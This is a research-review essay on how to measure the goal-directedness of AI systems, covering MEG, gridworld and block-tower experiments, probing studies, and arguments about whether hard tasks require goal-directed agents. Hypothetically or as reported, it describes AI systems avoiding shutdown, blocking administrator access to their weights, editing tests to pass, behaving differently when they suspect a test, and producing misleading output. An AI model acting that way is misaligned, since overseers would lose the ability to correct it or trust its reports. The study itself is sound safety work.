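MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the measure. The first is that multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change MEG, which is desirable because the units of utility are arbitrary. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a related method for inferring goals from behaviour, lacks this property if one simply plugs in a known utility function. For a mouse that always reaches the cheese, the average log probability would be −0.13 with the utilities above and −0.018 with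 those utilities doubled, as if the mouse had become more goal-directed.

Second, MEG always lies between zero and the sum of log n(D) over all decisions. A random policy scores zero, and a uniquely optimal policy reaches the maximum. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, since a longer task provides more evidence. If we treat ten mouse trials as one task, the 80 per cent mouse scores about 1.9, well above the 0.69 that a perfect mouse scores in one trial. So raw scores from tasks of different lengths aren't comparable.

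The third property is that a system has a MEG of zero towards anything its decisions can't affect. If the mouse can't affect whether the cheese arrives, it may still want the cheese, but its movements provide no evidence of that.

One drawback of MEG is that it scores a policy that reliably avoids a goal as highly as one that reliably reaches it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets 0.69, because the hypothesis that it minimises cheese predicts its moves perfectly. Similarly, an AI system that avoids shutdown in every trial would score as highly for the goal of being shut down as for the goal of staying on. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse than random. Anyone using MEG to assess power-seeking should do this, or at least report whether the system pursues or avoids the goal.

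### When the goal is unknown

We often suspect that a system has a goal without knowing which one. For example, a content recommender might be influencing its users' opinions in some unknown direction. In such cases, MEG takes the highest score over a set of utility functions. One way to choose the set is to name some target variables and allow any utility function over them. If the target for the mouse is getting the cheese, there are only three distinct cases, in which the mouse likes cheese, dislikes it or doesn't care. For larger problems, a neural network can represent the utility function, and a program can search for the version that best predicts what the system does. The search may miss the best version, so it only gives a lower bound on MEG.

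The score depends heavily on the choice of targets. If they include the system's own actions, every policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, which brings back the trivial utility function that Shah objected to. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. But if the targets leave out what the system cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. For example, a system that follows instructions pursues different outcomes when its instructions change, so it will look less goal-directed than it is if the instruction isn't among the targets.

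By a theorem about instrumental goals, if a system's decisions affect a final outcome only through some intermediate variable, its MEG towards that variable is at least as high as towards the final outcome. If the cancer system could influence the search for a treatment only by changing the project's bank balance, it would score at least as high for the balance as for the treatment. A high score for money would therefore not show that the system values money for its own sake. To find that out, we would need something like Kenton and colleagues' test of making the money useless.

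### Experiments in a gridworld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, and the goal is in the top right. A cliff runs along the top row, and with probability 0.3 the wind pushes the agent one square further up than its chosen move would take it. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square.

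In one experiment, the researchers made the goal easier to reach by extending it from one square to two, three and four. For each size, they measured how goal-directed a policy was when it was optimal for that goal.

| Squares in the goal | MEG towards the actual goal | MEG towards the best-fitting utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

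The score for the actual goal falls by half or more as the goal gets easier, apart from a small rise at four squares. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well at an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that the system was pursuing it. The score in the last column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A narrower goal of only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the goal the researchers set.

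The result shows that success at a hard task is stronger evidence of goal-directedness than success at an easy one, provided nobody built the route into the system. But the researchers varied only the goal, and every policy was optimal for its goal, so the experiment doesn't show that a system has to become more goal-directed to succeed. It therefore doesn't support claim 2, that hard tasks take goal-directed systems.

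Another experiment varied the quality of the policy by having the agent take a random action some of the time and the best action otherwise. MEG towards the actual goal was 37.8 for the optimal policy, 2.4 with 10 per cent random actions and 0.20 with 50 per cent. For the best-fitting utility function, MEG was still 26.1 with 10 per cent random actions and 2.9 with 50 per cent.

The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 is large given that only one move in ten is random. This is probably because a stray move beside a windy cliff greatly reduces utility, and MEG towards a known goal depends only on average utility. A system that works steadily towards its goal but sometimes blunders badly can therefore score nearly the same as one that hardly pursues the goal at all. This is a serious drawback for testing language models, because they sometimes blunder.

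MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, so a log of a system's behavior is not enough, and the calculation may be intractable in large environments. The score doesn't carry over to new conditions either. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as a measure of the *evidence* that certain variables provide, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goal-directedness.

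### A simpler ratio

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that is easier to compute. Their score is the probability that optimising a reward would produce a given policy, divided by the probability that picking a policy at random would produce it. If both methods are equally common, a classifier trained to tell the two kinds of policy apart can estimate this ratio. A policy with an estimated 80 per cent chance of coming from optimisation scores 0.8/0.2 = 4. They also use a stricter version in which only a few states carry a reward, because reaching those states usually requires looking further ahead.

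Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on policies for 10,000 small random environments with ten states and four actions. The most informative feature was whether the policy took actions that leave the agent where it is. Optimised policies did so less often, and they passed through states with more exits. Xu and Rivera point out that earlier mathematical work had linked the same features to power-seeking. This link creates a danger of circular reasoning. If we call a system goal-directed because it keeps its options open, we can't then cite its goal-directedness as an independent reason to expect it to keep its options open.

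They also fine-tuned a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token (a word or part of a word), and others from only one or ten random tokens in each sequence. A classifier using the models' internal activations could put the three kinds in the right order, even for models fine-tuned on a different set of problems. This only shows that the classifier can detect how a model was trained. Whether learning from fewer tokens makes a model more goal-directed in any ordinary sense is an open question.

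### Separating direction from capability

Suppose the cancer system has enough money to run six assays on each compound, but runs one and picks the wrong compound. It may be unable to combine six noisy results, or it may have that skill and not use it. MEG gives the same score in both cases because the outcome is the same. But the difference may matter for power-seeking. A system that lacks a skill may pursue its goal much more effectively once it gains the skill, whereas a system that doesn't use the skills it has might not make the effort to acquire resources either.

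Researchers who test AI systems make a similar distinction between competence and performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines competence as possessing a capability and performance as successfully showing it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, build a measure on the gap between the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they object that earlier measures, including MEG, often equate it with performance. The objection carries some weight, since Everitt also helped to develop MEG. Their score is

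GD = (actual − random) / (expected − random),

where "actual" is the model's average result on a task, "random" is the average result of choosing actions at random, and "expected" is the best average result possible for a system with the model's capabilities. A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of what it can do, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, a model with its measuring skills should reach 17 cm, and it actually reaches 16.5 cm. Its score is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does as well as its clumsiness allows.

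The hard part is finding the expected result. Everitt and colleagues do this by splitting a task into subtasks, testing the model on each separately, and simulating what would happen if it did equally well on all of them within the larger task. Their environment contains three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has random error, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. There are four tasks:

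- In *Information Gathering*, the model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks, so it needs to measure the blocks carefully.
- In *Cognitive Effort*, it knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which means comparing many arrangements.
- In *Plan and Execute*, it also has to build the towers step by step. There is a 20 per cent chance that the environment replaces its action with a random one, and a 20 per cent chance that a passage from Wikipedia appears as a distraction.
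- The *Combined* task is the same, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

For Information Gathering, the relevant subtask is to estimate the height of one block. The researchers record the errors a model makes when it does only this. The simulation then adds errors of that size to the true heights of a set of blocks, picks the two that appear tallest and records their true heights. The average over 10,000 repetitions is the expected result.

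They tested eight models in March and April 2025: three from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro), three from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo) and two from Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku). Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Both scored very high on Plan and Execute, even though no model solved that task perfectly. They seemed to fall slightly short of 1 on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though the small gap might have been due to chance. Several models made full use of their capabilities on Cognitive Effort.

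The models fell short mainly in measuring. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when it only had to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then went ahead and built a worse tower than it could have. The two GPT-4 models built a requested arrangement almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement.

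An alternative explanation is that models do worse on larger tasks because they involve more text. To check this, Everitt and colleagues had the Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single conversation at least as long as the one for the full task. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length doesn't fully explain the gap, though it did seem to matter for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

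The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable. Their order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, in a test of whether a model rebuilds a tower that falls down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" modestly improved its results on Information Gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

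The method assumes that a model tries harder on a short subtask than on a long task. If it also holds back on the subtasks, the estimate of its capabilities will be too low and its score too high. Poor planning can also look like a lack of effort. In three of the tasks, the models needed a hint that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. If a developer has trained a model to be brief and finish promptly, skipping measurements could serve that goal instead.

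That limits what we can infer about power-seeking from a low score, which shows only that the prompt isn't directing the system. The system could still be directed by something else. A high score doesn't show that the system would go to extremes either, since a system that measures a block ten times won't necessarily steal money to buy a better ruler. Everitt and colleagues say that excessive goal-directedness is a prerequisite for an AI using unethical or unsafe means towards a long-term goal, which is a weaker claim than saying it causes an AI to use them.

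The models tested are also old. Everitt and colleagues left out "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, because those often made up the environment's responses. Current coding agents mostly use thinking models and work for hours on a single task. Results from the same test on newer models are hard to find, so we can't assume that today's agents neglect their measurements in the same way.

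### Looking inside the model

A later study adds a second way to tell inability from lack of direction, which is to find out what the system believes. An agent that walks into a dead end because it mistakenly believes the goal is there is still pursuing the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The model sees a complete text map of a grid and moves one square at a time towards a goal. The grids range from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

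The model did worse as the task got harder. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent on open floors to 66.6 per cent in mazes. The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped rows and columns, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes don't affect the difficulty, and none of them made a statistically significant difference to the results, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on biases such as a tendency to move right.

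They also added a key to the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In a third layout, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of those runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same grid without the key. With about a hundred runs of each kind, this difference may be due to chance.

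The key is a small-scale version of the money in the cancer example. How strongly the model is drawn to it depends mostly on whether it helps, as one would expect of an instrumental goal. But the model is also drawn to keys that do nothing. Arghal and colleagues suggest this may be because keys usually mean progress in the games described in its training data. An observer who saw only the version with the door would have missed the model's attraction to useless keys.

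To study the model's beliefs, the researchers used *probes*, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activations. One probe predicted what was in each square of the grid. It was right for about 70 per cent of squares. On 11 by 11 grids it was right for 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a simpler linear probe. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but did badly on walls. After the model had reasoned about its next move, the probe's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent, perhaps because the model's activations by then had more to do with the move.

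The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map and found that, on average, 82.5 per cent were optimal. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures come from an inaccurate picture of the world rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is not very strong. On an open floor, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so a move that is wrong on the real grid will quite often be right on another map by luck. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded one did, with about 87 per cent of them optimal. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced a blurry map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When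 they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But some of that gain may be automatic, since more moves count as optimal when there are more candidates.

Another probe was used to test for plans by predicting the model's upcoming moves from its activations. Using activations from just before the model answered, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Using activations from before the model began reasoning, it predicted the next move 41.5 per cent of the time and all of the next five moves 7.3 per cent of the time. Chance would give 0.1 per cent for all five moves, but 7.3 per cent is still far too low to read plans reliably from the activations. This is some evidence of the internal planning that the structural definition requires, mostly over a few steps.

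Reading information from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. When the researchers altered the activations to suggest that the agent or the goal was elsewhere, the model's moves changed only if they altered every layer at once. Changing a single layer at the positions the probes had read had no effect. The study also covers only one model, on small, fully visible maps. The researchers dropped partly hidden maps because the model kept retracing its steps and entering known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did the same. On those maps, they couldn't tell whether a model lacked capability or wasn't goal-directed, which is a problem because most real tasks involve things that the agent can't see.

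### Whether the measurement can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that even better experiments can't measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of it.

Some of their objections concern special cases. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering about do equally well. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole can't be distinguished from one that moves at random. MEG is zero in both cases, which seems right for a measure of evidence, and the remedy is to test the mouse where its choices matter. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such technical problems could easily be addressed.

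Their objection about *granularity* is harder to answer. We can add a condition to any goal and get a slightly different goal that fits the same behaviour. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat the cheese now or only to have it. Their AI example is a system that blocks administrator access to its own weights. It might do this to stay as it is, to keep out intruders, or because a security guide recommends it.

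They also object that MEG models one agent in an environment that doesn't respond to it. When two mice compete for the cheese, one that walks away from it may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. To judge what either is trying to do, we have to model what each believes about the other. Methods for this exist, but they soon require an impractical amount of computation. The AI systems that worry people deal with humans and other AI systems all the time, so this is a real limit on the formal measures.

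Looking inside the system doesn't avoid the difficulty, they argue, because many different internal arrangements can produce the same goal. To illustrate, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the probe did no better than chance. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the system. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, with nothing inside it that stands for cheese.

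The experiment with the networks is weak evidence for such a general claim, because it shows only that one kind of probe couldn't read a task from raw weights. Arghal and colleagues looked at activations instead, and could read roughly where the model represented its goal as being. But a model can represent something's position without having the goal of reaching it, so reading that position isn't enough to identify a goal.

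A defender of measurement can accept that a score depends on how we describe the system but deny that this makes it arbitrary. Speed depends on the frame of reference, but two people who use the same frame will agree on the speed. Likewise, two people who agree on the candidate goal, the variables and the environment will calculate the same MEG. We also don't need to settle every detail of a system's goal to judge it. Whether the cancer system's goal is a treatment or a published treatment hardly matters unless the two predict different behaviour when the money runs out or somebody tries to stop the project. If they do, we can test the system in that situation.

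Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this kind of reply, and say the measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and limit the measures to appropriate settings. But they recommend instead simulating realistic settings with several agents and watching for features such as persistence, without attributing goals. This would help with the problem of the two mice, but persistence is always towards some outcome, so whoever runs the simulation still has to choose which outcomes to look for. The reply also doesn't answer their most important point for claim 5, which is that a score from one environment doesn't justify a prediction about another. Systems have rarely been measured in the situations where they could gain a lot of power.

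### Running a measurement

Suppose someone wants to know how strongly the coding agent from the previous section aims to do what the user asked.

1. Write down the candidate goal and its rivals before running anything. Here the rivals include making the tests pass and finishing quickly. Define each by its outcome, not by the agent's own actions.
2. Choose tasks in which the rivals predict different behaviour and the agent can affect the result, such as projects where it could pass by editing the tests.
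3. Measure the agent's capabilities on the parts of each task separately, and use the results to estimate how well it should do on the whole.
4. Run the whole task many times. Compare the result with the estimate and with random behaviour, and report the uncertainty.
5. Change details that shouldn't matter, such as file names, and then change something that should, such as whether a certain login is of any use.
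6. If the model's internals are available, check whether its mistakes fit what it appears to believe, and whether altering those beliefs changes what it does.
7. Report the score together with the goal, the tasks, the prompts, the version of the model and the date.

Several signs show that a measurement has gone wrong:

- A score well above 1 on Everitt and colleagues' scale means that the capability estimate was too low.
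- If the expected result is barely better than the random one, the score means very little, because a tiny change in either can move it a long way.
- If a rival goal predicts the behaviour equally well, the test hasn't identified the goal, however high the score.
- If the score changes a lot when someone rewords the prompt or redefines an outcome slightly, it may reflect the set-up more than the agent.
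- If the agent goes on collecting a resource after it has become useless, its earlier collecting is poor evidence that it was pursuing the assigned goal.
- If the agent writes that it is probably in a test, the score may not apply to its behaviour anywhere else.

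## Stating how hard a goal is, and whether it takes a goal-directed system

In the CliffWorld experiment, success at a harder task was stronger evidence of goal-directedness. Claim 2 is a stronger claim, since it implies that only goal-directed systems could do hard tasks reliably. To test it, we need a way to state how hard a task is.

### Difficulty in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how far a mind, or any other process, has steered events towards the outcomes it ranks highly. He counts the possible outcomes that the process ranks at least as high as the one that happened, then divides by the total number of possible outcomes. A small share means the process hit a small target. Since the shares are often tiny, he takes the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the share, which gives a number of bits. Each extra bit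 halves the share.

The same calculation works for plans. If we count sequences of actions instead of outcomes, we get the difficulty of a goal:

difficulty in bits = log₂(possible sequences ÷ sequences that succeed)

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, with 4 possible actions at each. There are 4^20 = 2^40 action sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. If 1,024 of them (2^10) succeed, the goal takes 40 − 10 = 30 bits, and a system that chose at random would succeed about once in a billion attempts.

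The result depends heavily on the action space. If we add a fifth action that never helps, there are 5^20 sequences but still 1,024 successes, so the difficulty rises to 36.4 bits. Yet the goal is no harder for anyone who ignores the new action. If the fifth action instead completes the task whenever the system uses it, about 99 per cent of sequences succeed and the difficulty drops to 0.02 bits. So the difficulty of the cancer task depends on the institute's equipment as well as on cancer, and on whether we describe the actions as movements of a pipette or as whole assays.

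The count also treats every sequence as equally likely, which isn't how any trained person or system behaves. Suppose that only one of the four actions works at ten of the steps and two work at the other ten, which gives the same 1,024 successful sequences. A technician who picks a workable action nine times out of ten will finish with probability 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, so the goal takes only 3 bits when measured against her habits. Yudkowsky makes the related point that people give little credit for solutions they find obvious, even ones a chimpanzee would struggle to find. Anyone who states a difficulty in bits should therefore also state the baseline behaviour it is measured against.

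Some early readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure ignores how many attempts a search takes. For example, two safes with nine-digit combinations both take about 30 bits to open, but a burglar needs at most 90 tries if the safe clicks whenever a digit is right, and may need a billion if it gives no sign until all nine are right. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't trying to measure effort. In a later discussion, *How to Measure Optimisation Power*, a defender of the measure added that it implicitly accounts for time and memory, because a system that runs out of either achieves nothing. That argument works for rating a system, but it doesn't help us rate a task before anyone has tried it.

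Someone who has the combination written down can open either safe immediately. A goal can therefore take many bits and still require no goal-directedness, provided someone else has already worked out how to achieve it. Yudkowsky says that a highly optimised result is strong evidence of an optimising process. That seems right, but the process may have been the person who wrote down the combination or, for an AI system, its training. This is why, in the argument about power, a hard goal must also be one for which nobody can specify the steps in advance.

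### Four sources of difficulty

Two goals can take the same number of bits for different reasons, and the reason affects what kind of system can achieve them.

- *Success is rare.* Perhaps only one compound in a billion does what the cancer project needs, even if testing each one takes a single step.
- *The task is long.* Each step may be easy, but hundreds of them have to go right.
- *Other agents oppose it.* A chess player's opponent looks for the positions she handles worst, so she can't expect typical obstacles.
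- *The required level is very high.* If one compound in a thousand shrinks tumours and one in a billion removes every cancer cell, raising the standard from the first to the second takes the goal from 10 bits to 30.

The simplest argument for claim 2 is based on task length. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will complete a 500-step task less than 1 per cent of the time. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it will succeed about 61 per cent of the time. So systems that can get back on course after a mistake are much more likely to complete long tasks, and this ability is close to what the robustness definition requires.

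But that isn't enough for the stronger definitions. The software that carries data over the internet can resend lost packets without planning, because its designers knew packets would get lost, so Claim 2 requires obstacles that nobody prepared for.

### Barnett and Gillen's argument

Barnett and Gillen assume that developers will eventually build AI systems capable of projects as large as the Manhattan Project, and that people will use them for such projects. They then ask what those systems must be like. Gillen once thought language models were safe because they only simulate, and that a little extra training would turn them into useful superhuman helpers without changing this. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, a series of brief posts, he calls this a mistake. He says he relied too much on what the best models of the time were like and didn't ask what a model would have to be like to be that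 useful.

Barnett and Gillen call a task hard if it has four properties. It has a large search space, in which only a tiny share of action sequences succeed. It is outcome-oriented, meaning people can describe success but not the steps, as when someone asks for a cake without giving a recipe. It is novel, so the system has to do things it wasn't trained to do. It is also diverse, requiring a wide range of skills. Barnett and Gillen admit that they can't define novelty precisely, but they have in mind a scale that runs from copying training data, through finding Go strategies nobody has seen before, to inventing special relativity from scratch.

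Much of what people want from AI isn't hard in this sense. Barnett and Gillen accept that a system that writes fairly simple code could be both commercially valuable and safe. Claim 1, that the tasks people most want done are hard, is therefore doubtful as a general claim about demand. But the argument only requires that some developers want and build AI that dramatically speeds up research, and this weaker version of claim 1 is easy to accept. Barnett and Gillen set the threshold at thirty times the human pace, at which the AI would be doing about 97 per cent of the work.

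They also give a formal condition for an outcome goal:

MI(a; g | s) ≤ ε

Here a is the system's early actions, s is a short sequence of later states, and g is the goal as the system represents it. MI is mutual information, which measures how much we learn about one thing from another, and ε is a small number. Once we know the later states, we learn almost nothing more from the early actions about whether the system achieved the goal. If the patient is free of cancer and unharmed, this goal is achieved whether the system ran simulations or assays first. The condition is reversed for constraints, such as always acting kindly or following a set procedure. Once we know the early actions and states, we learn almost nothing more from the final outcome about whether the system complied.

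Whether a goal meets the condition depends on what we include in the later states. Unapproved spending leaves a trace in the institute's accounts, so a ban on it could wrongly count as an outcome goal if the states include the accounts. Barnett and Gillen suggest including only the facts that are relevant to the goal. The condition also classifies only goals. A cancer treatment is an outcome goal regardless of who or what finds it, so Barnett and Gillen need a further argument that whatever finds it must be goal-directed.

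That argument compares storing a strategy for every possible obstacle in advance with working out a strategy when an obstacle arises. Suppose a project could meet any of a million obstacles but will meet only fifty, and each takes an hour of computing to solve. Preparing for all of them takes a million hours, while solving them as they arise takes fifty.

Solving obstacles as they arise saves less time when many projects use the same model, because developers can train the model once and copy it. If 100,000 such projects use the model, solving obstacles as they arise takes five million hours in total, which is more than preparing for them in advance. Based on time alone, we should expect systems to store solutions to common obstacles and work out the rest.

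Barnett and Gillen give another version of the argument, which doesn't depend on resource use. Nobody can store a strategy for a kind of obstacle that nobody has thought of. A system with only stored strategies may have none that fits such an obstacle, but a system that stores the desired outcome can study the obstacle and look for a way around it. The more new and varied the obstacles are, the harder it becomes to describe a successful strategy except by its result. This seems to be the best reason to believe claim 2 in the structural sense.

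Barnett and Gillen's final step is to argue by induction that a system that has overcome a hundred obstacles in pursuit of a goal can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. For example, a system designing a fusion rocket would repeatedly propose a design, build models to test what it doesn't know, and refine the design using the data. If it had solved a hundred varied problems of this form, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for such cases, would put the probability of it solving the next at 101/102, or about 99 per cent.

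However, the formula assumes that the next obstacle comes from the same class as the others. As an example of a limit, Barnett and Gillen describe a walking robot that recovers from a gentle poke but not from being knocked to the ground. A failed assay, a refused grant and an order to stop are all obstacles to the cancer project in some sense. Seeing how the system handled a hundred failed assays helps us a lot in predicting how it will handle the next one, but much less in predicting how it will respond to an order to stop.

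### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued for something similar two months earlier in *Ability to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks Correlates With Wanting Things in the Behaviorist Sense* (Soares, 2023). He was answering people who thought language models had refuted older worries about agents, since the models didn't seem to want anything. The models were also bad at long projects at the time, and Soares claimed that this was more or less the same fact as their not seeming to want anything.

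Soares uses "wanting" to mean only that a system causes an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. The system doesn't need to feel anything. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long projects take place in a large world where events keep disrupting people's plans. A system that switched to a new target after each disruption wouldn't finish them, so a system that does finish them must keep returning to the same target. Soares calls this connection between finishing long projects and wanting "almost tautological".

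Soares also claims, with even less argument by his own account, that the target need not be the one developers trained the system to pursue. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but they came to want good meals and the admiration of friends, and later invented birth control. He warns that by the time developers notice a mistake like this, they may have built a system that is very good at removing obstacles, including their attempt to shut it down.

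Soares and Yudkowsky returned to the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a summary in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, they hold that AIs trained for general competence will inevitably develop goals of their own. This is much stronger than the correlation in the title of Soares's post. It also treats both of his claims as inevitable, although only the claim that a capable system keeps returning to some target is close to a tautology.

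Some readers of the post doubted even that. One of Soares's examples of a long task was a book series with lots of foreshadowing, but a writer can handle that with an ordinary routine of deciding on the ending, making a note of it and adding hints to each chapter. Others found the argument more convincing for plans that events keep disrupting than for design work. This fits the four sources of difficulty, since length alone gives only a weak reason to expect wanting and unforeseen disruption gives a much better one.

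Some experimental evidence suggests that adaptability matters for long tasks. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025), researchers built simple tests of persistence, adaptability and other traits that they expected to precede success on such tasks. One adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with results on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real software projects. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. But the results are preliminary, and better models tend to do better at almost everything, so a high correlation doesn't show that adaptability causes the success. It also doesn't show that the models keep the same target outside the test.

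### Output that only looks good

Suppose the cancer system only reads the latest results and proposes the next experiment, and that it was rewarded in training when reviewers liked its proposals. It could become very good at proposing experiments without aiming at a cure. People would run the experiments, report what went wrong and ask for another proposal. The project might then overcome one obstacle after another, even though the system only writes text that looks good to a reviewer.

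A defender of Soares's argument can reply that the people and the system together keep returning to the same target, so the combination is goal-directed. That keeps claim 2 true but makes it much less worrying, because the people know the target and can change it. The reply is stronger if a program replaces the people, prompting the model for each next step and carrying it out. The combined system then acts on the world without anyone reading the proposals first, even if the model by itself has no goals.

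It is also doubtful that this kind of training would produce a cure. When research is new, reviewers can't always distinguish a good proposal from one that merely looks good. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that automated alignment research would contain undetected errors, because optimisation concentrates mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes a similar problem in today's models, whose output on very hard tasks is often extremely misleading, though the author hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way.

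The objection therefore shows that a system can earn high rewards for work that looks hard without being directed at the outcome, but not that it would reliably achieve the outcome, which is what claim 2 is about. Better checking would make high rewards a more reliable sign that the outcome had been achieved. Gillen accepts that AI assistance might make human evaluations of research 20 per cent more accurate, but thinks this is nowhere near enough. The figure is his rough guess, and his conclusion depends heavily on it.

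### Dividing the work among narrow services

Another way to do hard work without a single goal-directed system is to divide it up. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), calling it "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a bounded task, delivers the result and stops. In the cancer project, one service might suggest compounds, another predict their side effects and a third design the assays, while people decide what to do next. Drexler argued that services like these could together provide everything people want from a superintelligent agent, without any of them having long-term goals.

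A narrow service can still do something very hard. A participant in the online discussion *Alignment Research Requires Strong Consequentialist Reasoning* asks whether a theorem prover would count as a consequentialist (a system that chooses actions by their outcomes) if developers trained it like AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Such a prover is the product of a planning process and searches for something extremely rare. But it is short-sighted, and its task doesn't require it to have goals about what happens after it prints the proof. When a goal is hard only because success is rare, a goal-directed search within a very narrow domain may be enough.

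Barnett and Gillen's reply concerns long tasks that are full of surprises. They imagine a researcher who wants to work thirty times faster, using an assistant that very quickly completes tasks that would each take a human four hours. In a 12-hour day, she needs 360 hours of human work from it, or 90 tasks. That gives her eight minutes per task to understand four hours' worth of new science and choose the next task. In practice, the assistant would be directing the research.

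The assistant's memory is also a problem. Barnett and Gillen argue that if the researcher wipes it after every task, the assistant will spend all its time catching up. If she doesn't, it can learn and plan across tasks, so it is no longer a four-hour assistant. Some work also can't be judged in short pieces. If a proof would take a person 12 hours, she might not be able to tell a third of the way through whether the assistant was making progress.

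These difficulties are real but depend on the speed. At three times the normal pace, she would need only nine tasks a day, with 80 minutes for each, which sounds like an ordinary, if tiring, job. Written notes can also replace some of the memory, although a newcomer to a laboratory usually needs far longer than four hours to catch up from its notebooks. Barnett and Gillen make a good case that people can't keep directing narrow services while research moves thirty times faster, but they don't show that hard research at a lower speed requires one system that pursues the final outcome.

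### Whether goal-directedness carries over

Soares's definition of wanting is nearly the same as the robustness definition, so it too makes claim 2 almost true by definition. But then we learn nothing about a system from the claim beyond the success we have already seen. The system's goal-directedness supports a prediction about power-seeking only if it carries over to situations outside the task, such as a chance to take resources that nobody has given the system.

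Gillen and MacDermott disagree about this step in their unfinished dialogue, *Context Dependent Consequentialism*. MacDermott, who also led the work on MEG, accepts that an AI needs some goal-directedness to complete a six-month machine-learning project, because it has to break down its objective and revise its plans. But he thinks it could be a machine that only carries out research projects. It might know how to hack a server to get more processors but not do it, because training taught it to combine the habits of human researchers, and hacking wasn't one of them. He distinguishes how much a system knows from how much of that knowledge it uses for planning. The same model could plan many moves ahead in chess but tell jokes by repeating ones it has learned, without considering their effect.

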